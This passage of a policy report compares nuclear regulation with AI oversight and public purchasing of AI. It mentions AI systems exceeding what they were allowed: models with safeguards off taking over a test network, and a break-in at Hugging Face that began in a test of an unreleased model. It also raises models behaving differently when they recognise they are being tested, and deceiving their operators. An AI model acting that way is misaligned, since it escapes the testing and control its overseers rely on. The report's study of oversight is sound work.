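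People lower down the chain of command can also refuse orders. Patel recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not pass it on. A government whose soldiers and analysts were AI systems built to obey would lose this protection. Patel therefore wants AI to have a robust moral sense of its own. He acknowledges that what one person considers virtue in an AI, another may consider misalignment, and that a military might find a system that could refuse its orders even more alarming than a company that could.

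## What regulators and government testing bodies need to know

Licensing AI companies works only if officials can tell whether what a company says about its product is true. Nuclear regulators have checked such claims for half a century, with far more staff, paperwork and legal power than most AI bodies have.

### How a nuclear regulator checks a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a company that wants to run a reactor to show that the reactor is safe. The company writes a safety analysis report covering a list of accidents that the plant must survive. For one of these, a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, the company must calculate how hot the metal tubes around the fuel would get before emergency pumps flooded the core. The temperature must stay below 1,204 °C, because hotter tubes react quickly with steam and turn brittle.

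The Commission's engineers check the calculations, often with their own computer models, and send the company written questions. A committee of outside experts gives a separate opinion, and people who live nearby can ask for a hearing. This takes a long time. NuScale, an American company, filed about 12,000 pages on its new small reactor design, and the staff took about three and a half years to review them.

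After the plant opens, the NRC normally keeps at least two resident inspectors there. They live in the area, and they move on after seven years at most so that they do not grow too close to the company. The company must give them the same access its regular employees have, and its staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived.

The engineers also estimate how often something worse than the listed accidents might happen. As a benchmark, they want the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core to stay below about one in 10,000 a year. The United States has about 95 power reactors, so if all of them sat exactly at that limit, the expected number of such accidents would be

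95 × 1/10,000 ≈ 0.0095 a year

or about one a century. Analysts build these estimates from decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators fail. AI developers have no such records. The arithmetic would also work badly for them, because pumps at different plants mostly fail separately, while a flaw in a model is present in every copy at once.

For the 2026 budget year the NRC asked Congress for about $970 million, most of which companies with licences pay through fees. It also asked for about 2,800 staff, or around 30 per reactor, although some of them work on other matters, such as nuclear waste and medical radiation.

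### Why promotion and regulation had to separate

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and a dispute over emergency cooling did much to discredit that double role. In 1972 and 1973 the AEC held long hearings on whether its cooling rules were strict enough, and engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations behind the rules. The AEC was judging its own experts' doubts about reactors it was supposed to get built. It then lowered the temperature limit from 1,260 °C to the present 1,204 °C.

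Governments have put AI testing in the same departments or offices that promote industry. The American testing body belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and has "Innovation" in its name. The British one sits in the ministry that tries to attract AI investment, and the European Union's AI Office both enforces the law on AI and supports Europe's AI industry. This does little harm while a body only tests and advises, but it would matter much more if the same officials had to refuse a licence to a company their minister was praising.

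### Who pays for an accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not fully cover a large reactor accident and companies would not build reactors without cover. Each plant's owner now buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress decides what happens beyond that. After a serious accident, victims do not have to prove carelessness, and in return the owner's liability stops at the cap. Critics have good reason to call the cap a hidden subsidy, since other industries must buy insurance or bear the risk themselves.

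The shared pool gives each owner a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies also founded an institute that sends experienced operators to inspect members' plants. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, thinks AI companies could learn from this self-regulation because they too are "hostages of one another". But the nuclear institute works alongside a regulator that can shut down a plant, and AI companies in the United States have no such regulator.

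A pool for AI would have far fewer members. If five developers shared a $16 billion pool, each would owe $3.2 billion, roughly what Anthropic spent per month on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The companies could afford that, but the pool would fall far short of covering the worst cases they describe. Liability can push a company to prevent accidents that leave somebody able to sue. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed making such suits easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

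### Three AI testing bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was called the AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never authorised it. A draft bill in June 2026 would have authorised it, with $100 million a year for three years. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers and concentrates on national security risks, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026).

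The UK AI Security Institute is better funded and has hired senior people from the leading AI companies. It also began without legal powers and gets its access by agreement. Of the three, only the EU AI Office has powers like a regulator's. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model through an API or examine its source code, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

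| Body | Staff | Money | Legal powers | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | About 2,800 | About $970 million a year | Licences, fines, shutdown orders | Same as plant employees |
| CAISI | A few dozen in 2025 | Up to $10 million in 2024; $100 million a year proposed | None of its own | By agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About £66 million a year in 2025 | None when founded | By agreement, sometimes with safeguards off |
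| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025 | About €46 million to start | Information demands, tests, fines, withdrawal orders | By legal right |

The British institute shows that legal power and technical skill do not always go together. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Its staff built a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberate way in, and had two OpenAI models attack it. Both took over the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model had never taken it over. The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating, the company's highest for hacking risk.

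An official reading OpenAI's documents could have learned that the company rated its models as critical, but not whether the rating was right. To check the rating, the institute needed engineers who could build a realistic network, and it needed OpenAI to supply the models with their safeguards off. The institute disclosed that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. So the result doesn't show that the models could break into a well-defended company, though it is a much better guide than a developer's summary.

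Testing of this kind gets harder as models improve. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, saying it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. The British institute also has a more practical problem, because once models beat its hardest network every time, it can no longer use that network to measure how much better the next model is.

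### The cryptography disclosures

Governments ought to be especially good at judging findings about cryptography. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has employed mathematicians to make and break codes since 1952, and a second mathematician can check a claimed weakness step by step. In the months before December 2026, AI companies privately gave governments such findings to judge, and the public first heard about this on 2 December.

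A joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) says that each company, while testing unreleased models, discovered flaws in part of the cryptography that keeps internet traffic secure. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics. The companies reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not disclosed which algorithms are affected, what methods they used or exactly when they made the discoveries. Without those dates, outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that they reported the flaws "promptly".

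On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. It also said, with two other agencies, that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid, and expected the threat to remain a matter for national security agencies rather than criminals.

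The NCSC kept its timetable, under which the most important British systems should switch by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines were not optional. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what they found, plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. The gap does not prove that the British timetable is too slow, because a software company can change its systems faster than a hospital or a power grid operator can. But a hospital manager who has to choose between the two dates cannot see the evidence behind either.

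In a statement on 3 December, NIST (2026), which sets the civilian standards, reaffirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards after reviewing research by Anthropic. It also promised a faster schedule for retiring the older standards but gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, which reported the statement. The research was a separate set of results, published on 30 November, about the lattice mathematics that underlies the main new standards. A panel of outside cryptographers found that Anthropic's attack would take more computation than attacks already known. Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a computer can verify that a proof is correct, but someone still has to work out what the proof means for systems in use.

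The agencies seem to have made that second judgement competently and quickly, but they did much worse at explaining it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST named no algorithms and did not link to its statement from its home page, and that the experts who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, with reason. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted, and it withdrew the method in 2014 after evidence that the NSA might have built in a back door. The NSA also attacks codes as well as protecting them, a conflict of interest like the one that helped to end the AEC.

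The episode also depended on the companies' goodwill, because no federal law required them to report what they had found. Cryptography is an easier case than AI because the government has seventy years of experience with it, while no agency has comparable experience in judging whether a model will deceive its operators.

### American proposals for oversight

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to new models. The reviews are voluntary. When the plan leaked in May, Hatheway objected that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that a group designed with the companies would not be independent. The administration imposed consequences on 12 June, when it used export controls to make Anthropic cut off two models, but it had no published procedure for doing so.

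In September the heads of the main companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The White House then unveiled a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, October 2026). The task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

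*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals from members of Congress for firmer oversight. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force.

- **The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet standards set by the government, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. The bill is a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican.
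- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to nuclear practice, because its evaluators would resemble resident inspectors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic similarly proposed independent evaluators with "employee-like access" on 30 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The NRC's inspectors have almost the same access. But AI companies change their models all the time, while a reactor stays much the same for decades, so evaluators would have to follow the research as well as the finished product.

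Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. That delay is long for AI, but CAISI could hardly do the work sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to do the testing. As an illustration, if five developers each produced six models a year and testing each model took ten people six weeks, the work would come to 1,800 person-weeks, or about 40 people working full time. Testing every model that companies use internally could multiply that figure several times. Even then, the staff would be far smaller than the NRC's, so the number of people needed is a smaller obstacle than finding people who can do the tests.

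A law also has to cover the kind of event it is meant to address. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, two congressmen introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order that an AI system be slowed down or shut down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers incidents outside structured testing, and systems that companies offer to others. The break-in began during a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might well not have covered the event that prompted it.

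None of these bills is law. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

### Capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. Separating the regulator from the industry's promoters helps, but does not prevent capture. In late 2001 the NRC's staff wanted the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio to shut by the end of the year for an inspection, but they let it run until February after the owner objected. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Resident inspectors had been on site throughout.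 The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had influenced the delay.

AI regulators would face more pressure of this kind, because most people who can evaluate a frontier model work for the companies that build them. Hatheway says nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Private auditors have another difficulty, because the developers they judge are also their customers. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have licensed auditors, and congressional investigators would have examined the auditing market every year. In the newsletter article *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, Amuse on X worries that too few auditors would qualify and new companies would wait months for one. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that it would be simpler for the government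 to do the testing itself, perhaps faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier developers.

Companies also try to shape the law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might have made a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Amodei's outline six weeks later was considerably stricter and would give the government power to block unsafe models. The criticism may have worked, or the company's view of the risks may have changed. Legislators who can't judge a technical clause for themselves depend on the company's position, which can change within weeks.

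### Vague standards

Nuclear engineers can argue about whether a fuel tube will reach 1,204 °C, but the limit is a specific number. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This sets a clear threshold for the amount of harm but not for its likelihood, which nobody can calculate for a new model. An auditor would have to decide whether a company held the risk to an "acceptable" level, and two honest auditors could disagree.

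Regulators could instead write rules about test results. A rule might forbid the release of any model that can take over a hardened test network unless the model's safeguards survive several weeks of attack by government testers. Companies would know what standard they had to meet, and courts could check whether they had met it. But such rules cover only the dangers that someone has thought to test for, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Regulators would also have to replace their tests about as often as developers replace their models.

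The remaining choice is who writes the standard. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders that the government must set binding standards because companies cannot be trusted to set their own. The principle is persuasive, but companies currently know more about their models than the government does. If the government wrote detailed rules today, it would probably borrow most of them from the companies' own safety policies.

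### Abuse of power

A vague standard is also easy to abuse, and Patel worries that terms such as "autonomy risk" could be used this way. A company whose model an official had called an unacceptable risk would struggle to prove otherwise. The July FRONTIER Act combined emergency restrictions with limited court review of provisional orders, though it kept the right to bring constitutional claims. Some limit on review makes sense if a model is about to cause a disaster, since a trial would take too long. But a company can lose most of a model's commercial value in a few months.

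Congress tried to protect nuclear licensing from politics by giving the NRC five commissioners with staggered terms, no more than three of them from one party. That protection has weakened. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. The AI bills would offer less protection, because they give the power to the Commerce Department, whose secretary serves at the president's pleasure. Representative Pramila Jayapal would instead make the largest AI companies seek a charter from Congress itself, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her plan would take the decision away from the president but give it to several hundred politicians who accept campaign donations and have no means of testing a model.

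Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for each refusal, along with the test results, would be a more useful protection. Only the dangerous details would be removed. The company could then dispute the findings, and outside experts could check whether the regulator treated competing companies alike. The regulator could do this only if its own staff had run the tests or understood them well enough to defend them in court.

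## What technical staff change in government purchasing, and why they are hard to hire

Most public bodies will buy advanced AI rather than regulate it, and buyers need many of the same skills as regulators. A regulator with legal powers can at least demand a company's documents, while a school board or benefits office has only what the seller tells it and what its own staff can work out.

### What the seller knows and the contract leaves out

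A seller usually knows more about a product than the buyer does, a gap that economists call information asymmetry. The gap hardly matters for road salt, which a city can weigh and test, but it is wide for a chatbot, because the people who know how often it gives wrong answers work for the seller. City employees interviewed for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) said that vendors often left out basic facts unless asked. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor whether it might give people false information.

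Asking vendors for written answers helps less than one might hope. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has a fact sheet with 23 questions for AI vendors. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, read 39 completed sheets and found that 21 reported no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance. Other vendors gave figures such as 90 per cent accuracy "based on internal testing" without describing the tests. One reason is that many of the sheets are public, so competitors and lawyers can read them. Another is that several vendors saw the form mainly as a chance to advertise.

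Even a detailed answer from a vendor is useful only to someone who can interpret it. One city privacy specialist said that her department asked vendors for a standard statistic but had no idea what value would be good. *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that predicts reoffending and is equally accurate for black and white defendants, but its errors rate black defendants as too dangerous and white defendants as too safe. An official who had asked only for accuracy by race would approve it.

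Buyers still face problems after the purchase, because no contract can cover everything that might go wrong. A vendor may add AI to software that a city already uses, or the people the system serves may change. Zick and colleagues give the example of a tumour detector that starts to receive scans of younger patients after doctors lower the screening age. Contracts also last a long time for such a fast-moving technology. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, cite a set of American state AI contracts that last seven years on average, while ChatGPT is four years old.

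Kim and Kesari also describe a system Michigan bought in 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment claims. Within two years it had wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, and Kim and Kesari put its false-positive rate at 93 per cent. The contract contained no meaningful terms on testing for bias or independent audits. Checking a sample of a few hundred cases by hand would have exposed such a high error rate, but someone had to think to ask for it.

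### What a better test is worth

An invented example shows how much a buyer's ability to test matters. Suppose that a share s of the AI products on offer would work as promised, and that the buyer's test gives the right verdict on a share a of them, good and bad alike. Then

share of accepted products that work = (a × s) / (a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s))

If 30 of every 100 products would work and a buyer's test is right 60 per cent of the time, the buyer accepts 18 good products and 28 bad ones. Then 39 per cent of its purchases work, compared with 30 per cent if it chose by tossing a coin. If the test is right 90 per cent of the time, the buyer accepts 27 good products and 7 bad ones, and 79 per cent of its purchases work.

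| Accuracy of the test | Accepted products that work, if 30% of offers are good | Accepted products that work, if 15% of offers are good |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 21% |
| 75% | 56% | 35% |
| 90% | 79% | 61% |

The last column accounts for sellers learning which customers are easy to fool. A bad product gets past the weak tester 40 per cent of the time and past the good one 10 per cent, so weak testers will probably attract more bad products over time. The economist George Akerlof described a similar decline in quality in 1970, using the used-car market as his example.

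Adding more weak reviewers is a poor substitute for having a good one. Suppose about 30 per cent of the products offered to an agency work, and five reviewers, each right 60 per cent of the time and judging independently, must all approve a purchase. About 76 per cent of the products they approve will work, a lower share than a single reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time would achieve. They will also reject 92 of every 100 products that work. Real reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps even less.

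### The smart buyer

The American government worried about its ability to judge contractors long before it bought any AI. By the early 1960s it relied on private firms for much of its research and development, and President Kennedy asked his budget director, David Bell, to review the practice with the heads of the Pentagon, the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA. In his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, Kennedy (1962) told Congress that he had approved the result, which became known as the Bell Report.

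The Bell Report recommended that the government keep relying heavily on contractors, according to Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021). But officials had to know enough to keep a contractor's technical advice from becoming, in practice, the government's decision. The report warned that the government's own research establishments were losing competence, partly because contractors were competing for the same scarce people. It proposed more challenging work for government laboratories, more authority for their directors, looser civil service rules and higher pay. Most of these proposals could be made for AI today.

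The political scientist Donald Kettl popularised the term "smart buyer" three decades later. In *Sharing Power* (1993), he found that governments had often been poor judges of the markets they bought from, and that the trouble grew as competition weakened. This is a bad sign for frontier AI, which only a handful of companies sell. Kettl (2016) told Congress that the best-run private companies also depend on suppliers, and that they say clearly what they want, choose suppliers well and keep checking quality.

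Kelman argues in *Remaking Federal Procurement* that a smart buyer needs to be able to plan a purchase, pick the right supplier and manage the contract, but does not need to know how to build the computer or school it is buying. Kelman, who ran federal procurement policy in the 1990s, is probably right about most purchases, including many AI ones. For example, a city that wants software to transcribe meetings needs a sensible trial and somebody who understands error rates.

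This view is harder to apply to frontier models, because testing one takes skills close to those needed to build it. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, needed its own engineers to check OpenAI's rating of a model's hacking ability.

### How much the people matter

A buyer's skill is easiest to measure when everybody is buying the same thing. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) used records of 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. They grouped the contracts by wording to compare like with like. Because many officials worked for several organisations and many organisations used several officials, they could separate the effects of the two. Together, officials and organisations accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in prices, split about equally. Raising the worst quarter of buyers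 to the level of the 75th percentile would save about 12 per cent of spending, or $10 billion a year.

Best and colleagues also studied a rule that favoured Russian-made goods by paying winning sellers of foreign goods only 85 per cent of their bid. The rule cut prices by 12 per cent when the least effective quarter of officials applied it, because it drew in more local bidders, but by only 0.7 per cent when the most effective quarter did. Standard contract clauses for AI may likewise help small towns more than a ministry that has its own engineers.

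Prices are hard to compare across complicated contracts because no two jobs are alike, so *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) counts delays, cost overruns and renegotiations instead. It covers 122,533 American federal contracts for services and construction from 2010 to 2015, and measures the competence of 96 federal bureaus by employees' ratings of their own unit's work in a yearly survey. Simply comparing bureaus would be misleading, since NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest ratings but worse delays and overruns than the Justice Department, which was rated near the bottom. This is presumably because what the two agencies buy is harder to deliver.

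To separate the effect of an office's competence from the difficulty of its contracts, the study used deaths among staff. When a fairly young, well-paid employee dies, a badly run office suffers more than a well-run one, and the death is unrelated to how difficult the office's contracts are. The study estimated that an increase in competence of one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely offices differ) cut delays by 23 per cent and cost overruns by 29 per cent, and halved the number of renegotiations. Cooperation within the office seemed to matter more than individual skill, though the evidence for that is only suggestive. The main weakness is that the measure of competence relied on employees' ratings of their own work. A death may also slow an office's contracts directly, through grief or extra workload, in which case the method would overstate the effect of competence.

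The study in this literature that comes closest to frontier technology covers 1,750 American research contracts, most of them military. *Buyers' role in innovation procurement* (Decarolis, de Rassenfosse and colleagues, 2021) found that a rise of 1 per cent in the share of key managers who died in the six months before an award reduced the patents from a contract by 32 per cent. The average contract produced only 0.13 patents, so this is a fall from about 13 patents per hundred contracts to 9. Deaths after the award had a much smaller effect. This difference in timing seems more useful than the size of the fall, because it suggests that expertise matters most when officials are deciding what to ask for and whom to choose.

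*State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Slattery and Nober, 2025), a newer study of roads, supports this. It linked about 1,700 Californian highway projects to the state engineers who ran them. Moving from an engineer at the 25th percentile of quality to one at the 75th lowered costs by 14 per cent, or $384,000 on the median project. The project head, who is involved from the planning stage, mattered most. Good construction supervisors lowered total costs only when working under a good project head. The study measured quality by how much engineers earned beyond what their job title and the year would predict, which partly reflects experience. A separate test that does not depend on this measure found that average project costs rose by 4.3 per cent when an extra 1 per cent of a district's engineers retired.

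In Italy, too, better-qualified managers awarded and finished public works faster, according to *Procurement Managers and Effective Tendering* (Baltrunaite, Maltese and colleagues, 2025).

There seems to be no comparable study of AI purchases, but the results above make it very likely that skilled staff would save money and time on AI, as they do on medicines, services and roads. They are much weaker evidence that such staff would catch a harmful system. By the measures used in all of these studies, Michigan's fraud detector would have been a success if it had arrived on time and at the agreed price.

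However, Romero (2025), in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Political Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that more capable bureaucracies were more likely to steer contracts to well-connected firms, because their officials knew how to manipulate the process without attracting attention. A government that hires AI experts to buy from a few politically active companies should also keep its auditors.

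### Why the staff are scarce

Pay is the most obvious reason technical staff are hard to hire. The Californian project heads earn about $154,000 a year including benefits, while senior engineers in private firms earn $210,000 to $380,000. Liscow and colleagues calculate that an engineer one standard deviation better than average saves about $749,000 a year, so the state would save money by matching private pay, but public pay scales keep salaries within a narrow range. Liscow adds in *State Capacity for Building Infrastructure* that as public pay has fallen behind, governments have moved more of the work to contractors, which raises costs.

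The pay gap is much wider in AI. The main American federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025, while leading AI companies offered researchers far more, even before shares. Local government is even worse off. *Fault Lines* (2026) suggests that British councils should hire for practical skills instead of prestigious AI qualifications, to compete less directly with technology companies. That could work for a council choosing a chatbot, but a national testing body needs some of the same people the companies want.

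Hiring is also slow and often clumsy. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, gives the example of Jack Cable, who in 2017 beat about 600 other security researchers in a Pentagon contest to find flaws in its software. The Pentagon's digital team encouraged him to apply for a job. A personnel officer rejected him because the officer could not see how the programming tools on his CV matched the job description. The team asked personnel staff to talk to him, and the staff advised him to sell computers at Best Buy, an electronics chain, for a few years and then reapply. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials intervened.

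Pahlka, who helped found the US Digital Service, a White House technology team, thinks the cause is that sensible rules become more rigid as they pass down a hierarchy. The law says that agencies should hire on merit. Each layer below interprets this a little more cautiously, until only personnel specialists may judge candidates, because nobody can accuse them of favouritism. Similarly, in software security, engineers should pick the relevant protections from a list of about 300, but in practice officials demand all of them. Everyone in the chain must approve a launch, even though few understand the software. Like the five weak reviewers in the earlier example, this system rejects good products, and it also rejects good people like Cable.

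Pahlka's argument fits some evidence from Europe but not all of it. *What Are the Priorities of Bureaucrats?* reports experiments with more than 900 procurement officials in Finland and Germany. They cared most about avoiding suppliers with a bad record, and more about avoiding unexpectedly high prices than about finding low ones. That is the caution Pahlka describes. But the officials said they had considerable discretion, so rigid rules can't be the whole explanation. They also had few rewards for doing well, and officials who gain nothing from a good purchase but may suffer for a bad one will be careful under almost any rules.

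The hiring rules serve a purpose. They date from a time when politicians gave government jobs to their friends, and Romero's findings suggest that the temptation remains. Pahlka's most practical proposal is to let engineers assess engineers, which avoids a trade-off between preventing favoritism and hiring skilled people. The Digital Service and the federal personnel office tried this and got better recruits, and the law already allows it.

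### Cuts and new schemes

In 2025 the American government lost many of its technical staff. In March the Trump administration closed 18F, a team of about 90 technologists who helped other agencies build and buy software. The US Digital Service became the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting campaign, and 21 of its staff resigned together in February. The Biden administration had recruited more than 200 AI specialists with simplified hiring rules, but many were still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss.

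NASA, which scored so well in the contract study, lost nearly 22 per cent of its civil servants in 2025, affecting 25 of its 36 major projects, according to *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's spending auditor. GAO found that most of the 18 projects in development had no new delays or overruns in the past year. But those projects had already passed the planning stage, where the research on patents and highways suggests that losing experts does the most harm. The 17 projects still in planning will be a better test of how the staff losses affect NASA's work.

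In December 2025 the administration began to hire again through the US Tech Force, which aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. The pay is roughly $150,000 to $200,000, which is good by government standards, and partner companies such as Apple, Google and Nvidia have agreed to consider recruits for jobs after their terms end. But the terms are shorter than the average contract in the R&D study, which ran for two and a half years, so a recruit who helped to plan such a purchase on the first day would usually leave before it was finished.

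The British AI Security Institute pays its specialists outside the normal civil service scales. In 2025 it advertised senior research posts at £145,000, of which about £69,000 was ordinary salary and the rest a special allowance for technical talent. This is still well below what the leading companies pay, so the senior people who left them for the institute presumably came for early access to unreleased models and for work that few other employers can match. The Bell Report recommended more challenging work in government laboratories for the same reason. Other public bodies will find this hard to copy, because even if a benefits office raises its salaries, it has no unreleased models for its engineers to test.

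### Borrowing expertise

A government that cannot hire experts can borrow them from companies. Staff on loan know the technology and arrive quickly, but they expect to go back and may hold shares in their employer. Federal law generally bars officials from decisions that affect their own finances. For someone on loan from a frontier AI company, that should rule out judging its models and probably its rivals' models too, which is most of the work an agency would want done. They also return knowing how the government tests models and what competitors disclosed. Universities are a safer source, although many academics depend on the companies for research money or computing power.

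The national laboratories offer a more permanent arrangement. The government owns most of them and contractors run them, much as DuPont ran Hanford, so their scientists are not on the civil service pay scale. They have long experience doing secret work and judging weapons that other laboratories designed. But the Genesis Mission is making them partners of the AI companies, which weakens them as judges of AI. A laboratory that wants a company's models for its own research has some reason to test them leniently.

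Agencies can also pay outside evaluators and consultants. Some American cities hired advisory firms such as Gartner to study the AI market, and others asked academics to evaluate a trial. Consultants are easy to find, but they can have the same conflict of interest as private auditors. Highway officials and builders in the American survey mostly agreed that relying on consultants raises costs. Zick and colleagues add that someone must check whether the experts are qualified. They suggest that a public body certify AI assessors, as in other kinds of inspection, but that body would need its own experts.

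Governments could also share a specialist team, and a rough calculation suggests that small ones should. Kim and Kesari put the median state contract for AI at about $1 million. Nobody has shown how much a good specialist saves on AI contracts, but a saving of 14 per cent, as on the Californian roads, would be $140,000 per contract. A specialist who cost $300,000 a year would then have to work on just over two new contracts a year to break even. Since contracts last about seven years, an agency would need around 15 running at once. Few towns have that many, but a state or a group of cities does. The calculation leaves out the value of preventing harm, which in Michigan would have been far more than the price of the software.

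Some governments already have such teams. Officials Zick and colleagues interviewed in Canada, Brazil and Singapore said the hard part was persuading other agencies to ask for help early. Their teams coped by being friendly and visible, and they handled only a few AI purchases a year.

Experts also need the power to refuse a purchase. In one American city, a vendor told the IT director that basic figures on its model's performance were "proprietary". City policy required an AI review before any purchase, so she turned the product down. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

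## How a government buys an AI system, step by step

The power to refuse a bad product helps only if somebody notices its faults in time. A purchase offers several chances to do so, and missing an early one usually causes problems later. Suppose a benefits ministry wants an assistant that answers claimants' questions, such as whether a part-time job will reduce their payments. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions recently sought something similar. According to TechRadar's *UK Government department to use AI in benefits claims*, it invited bids for an AI agent that would work out what callers wanted, send them to the right staff and let some serve themselves. It expected to spend up to £23.4 million, more than double its earlier estimate, on a contract that could run until July 2032.

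### The rules in late 2026

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), issued by the head of the White House budget office, sets the main rules for how American agencies buy AI. The rules apply to tenders issued since the end of September 2025 and to older contracts renewed after that date. They exempt intelligence agencies, national security systems and common products with some AI inside, such as word processors. An agency must bring together staff with legal, technical and purchasing skills, test the products on offer before choosing one where practicable, and write contract terms on data, privacy and dependence on one supplier.

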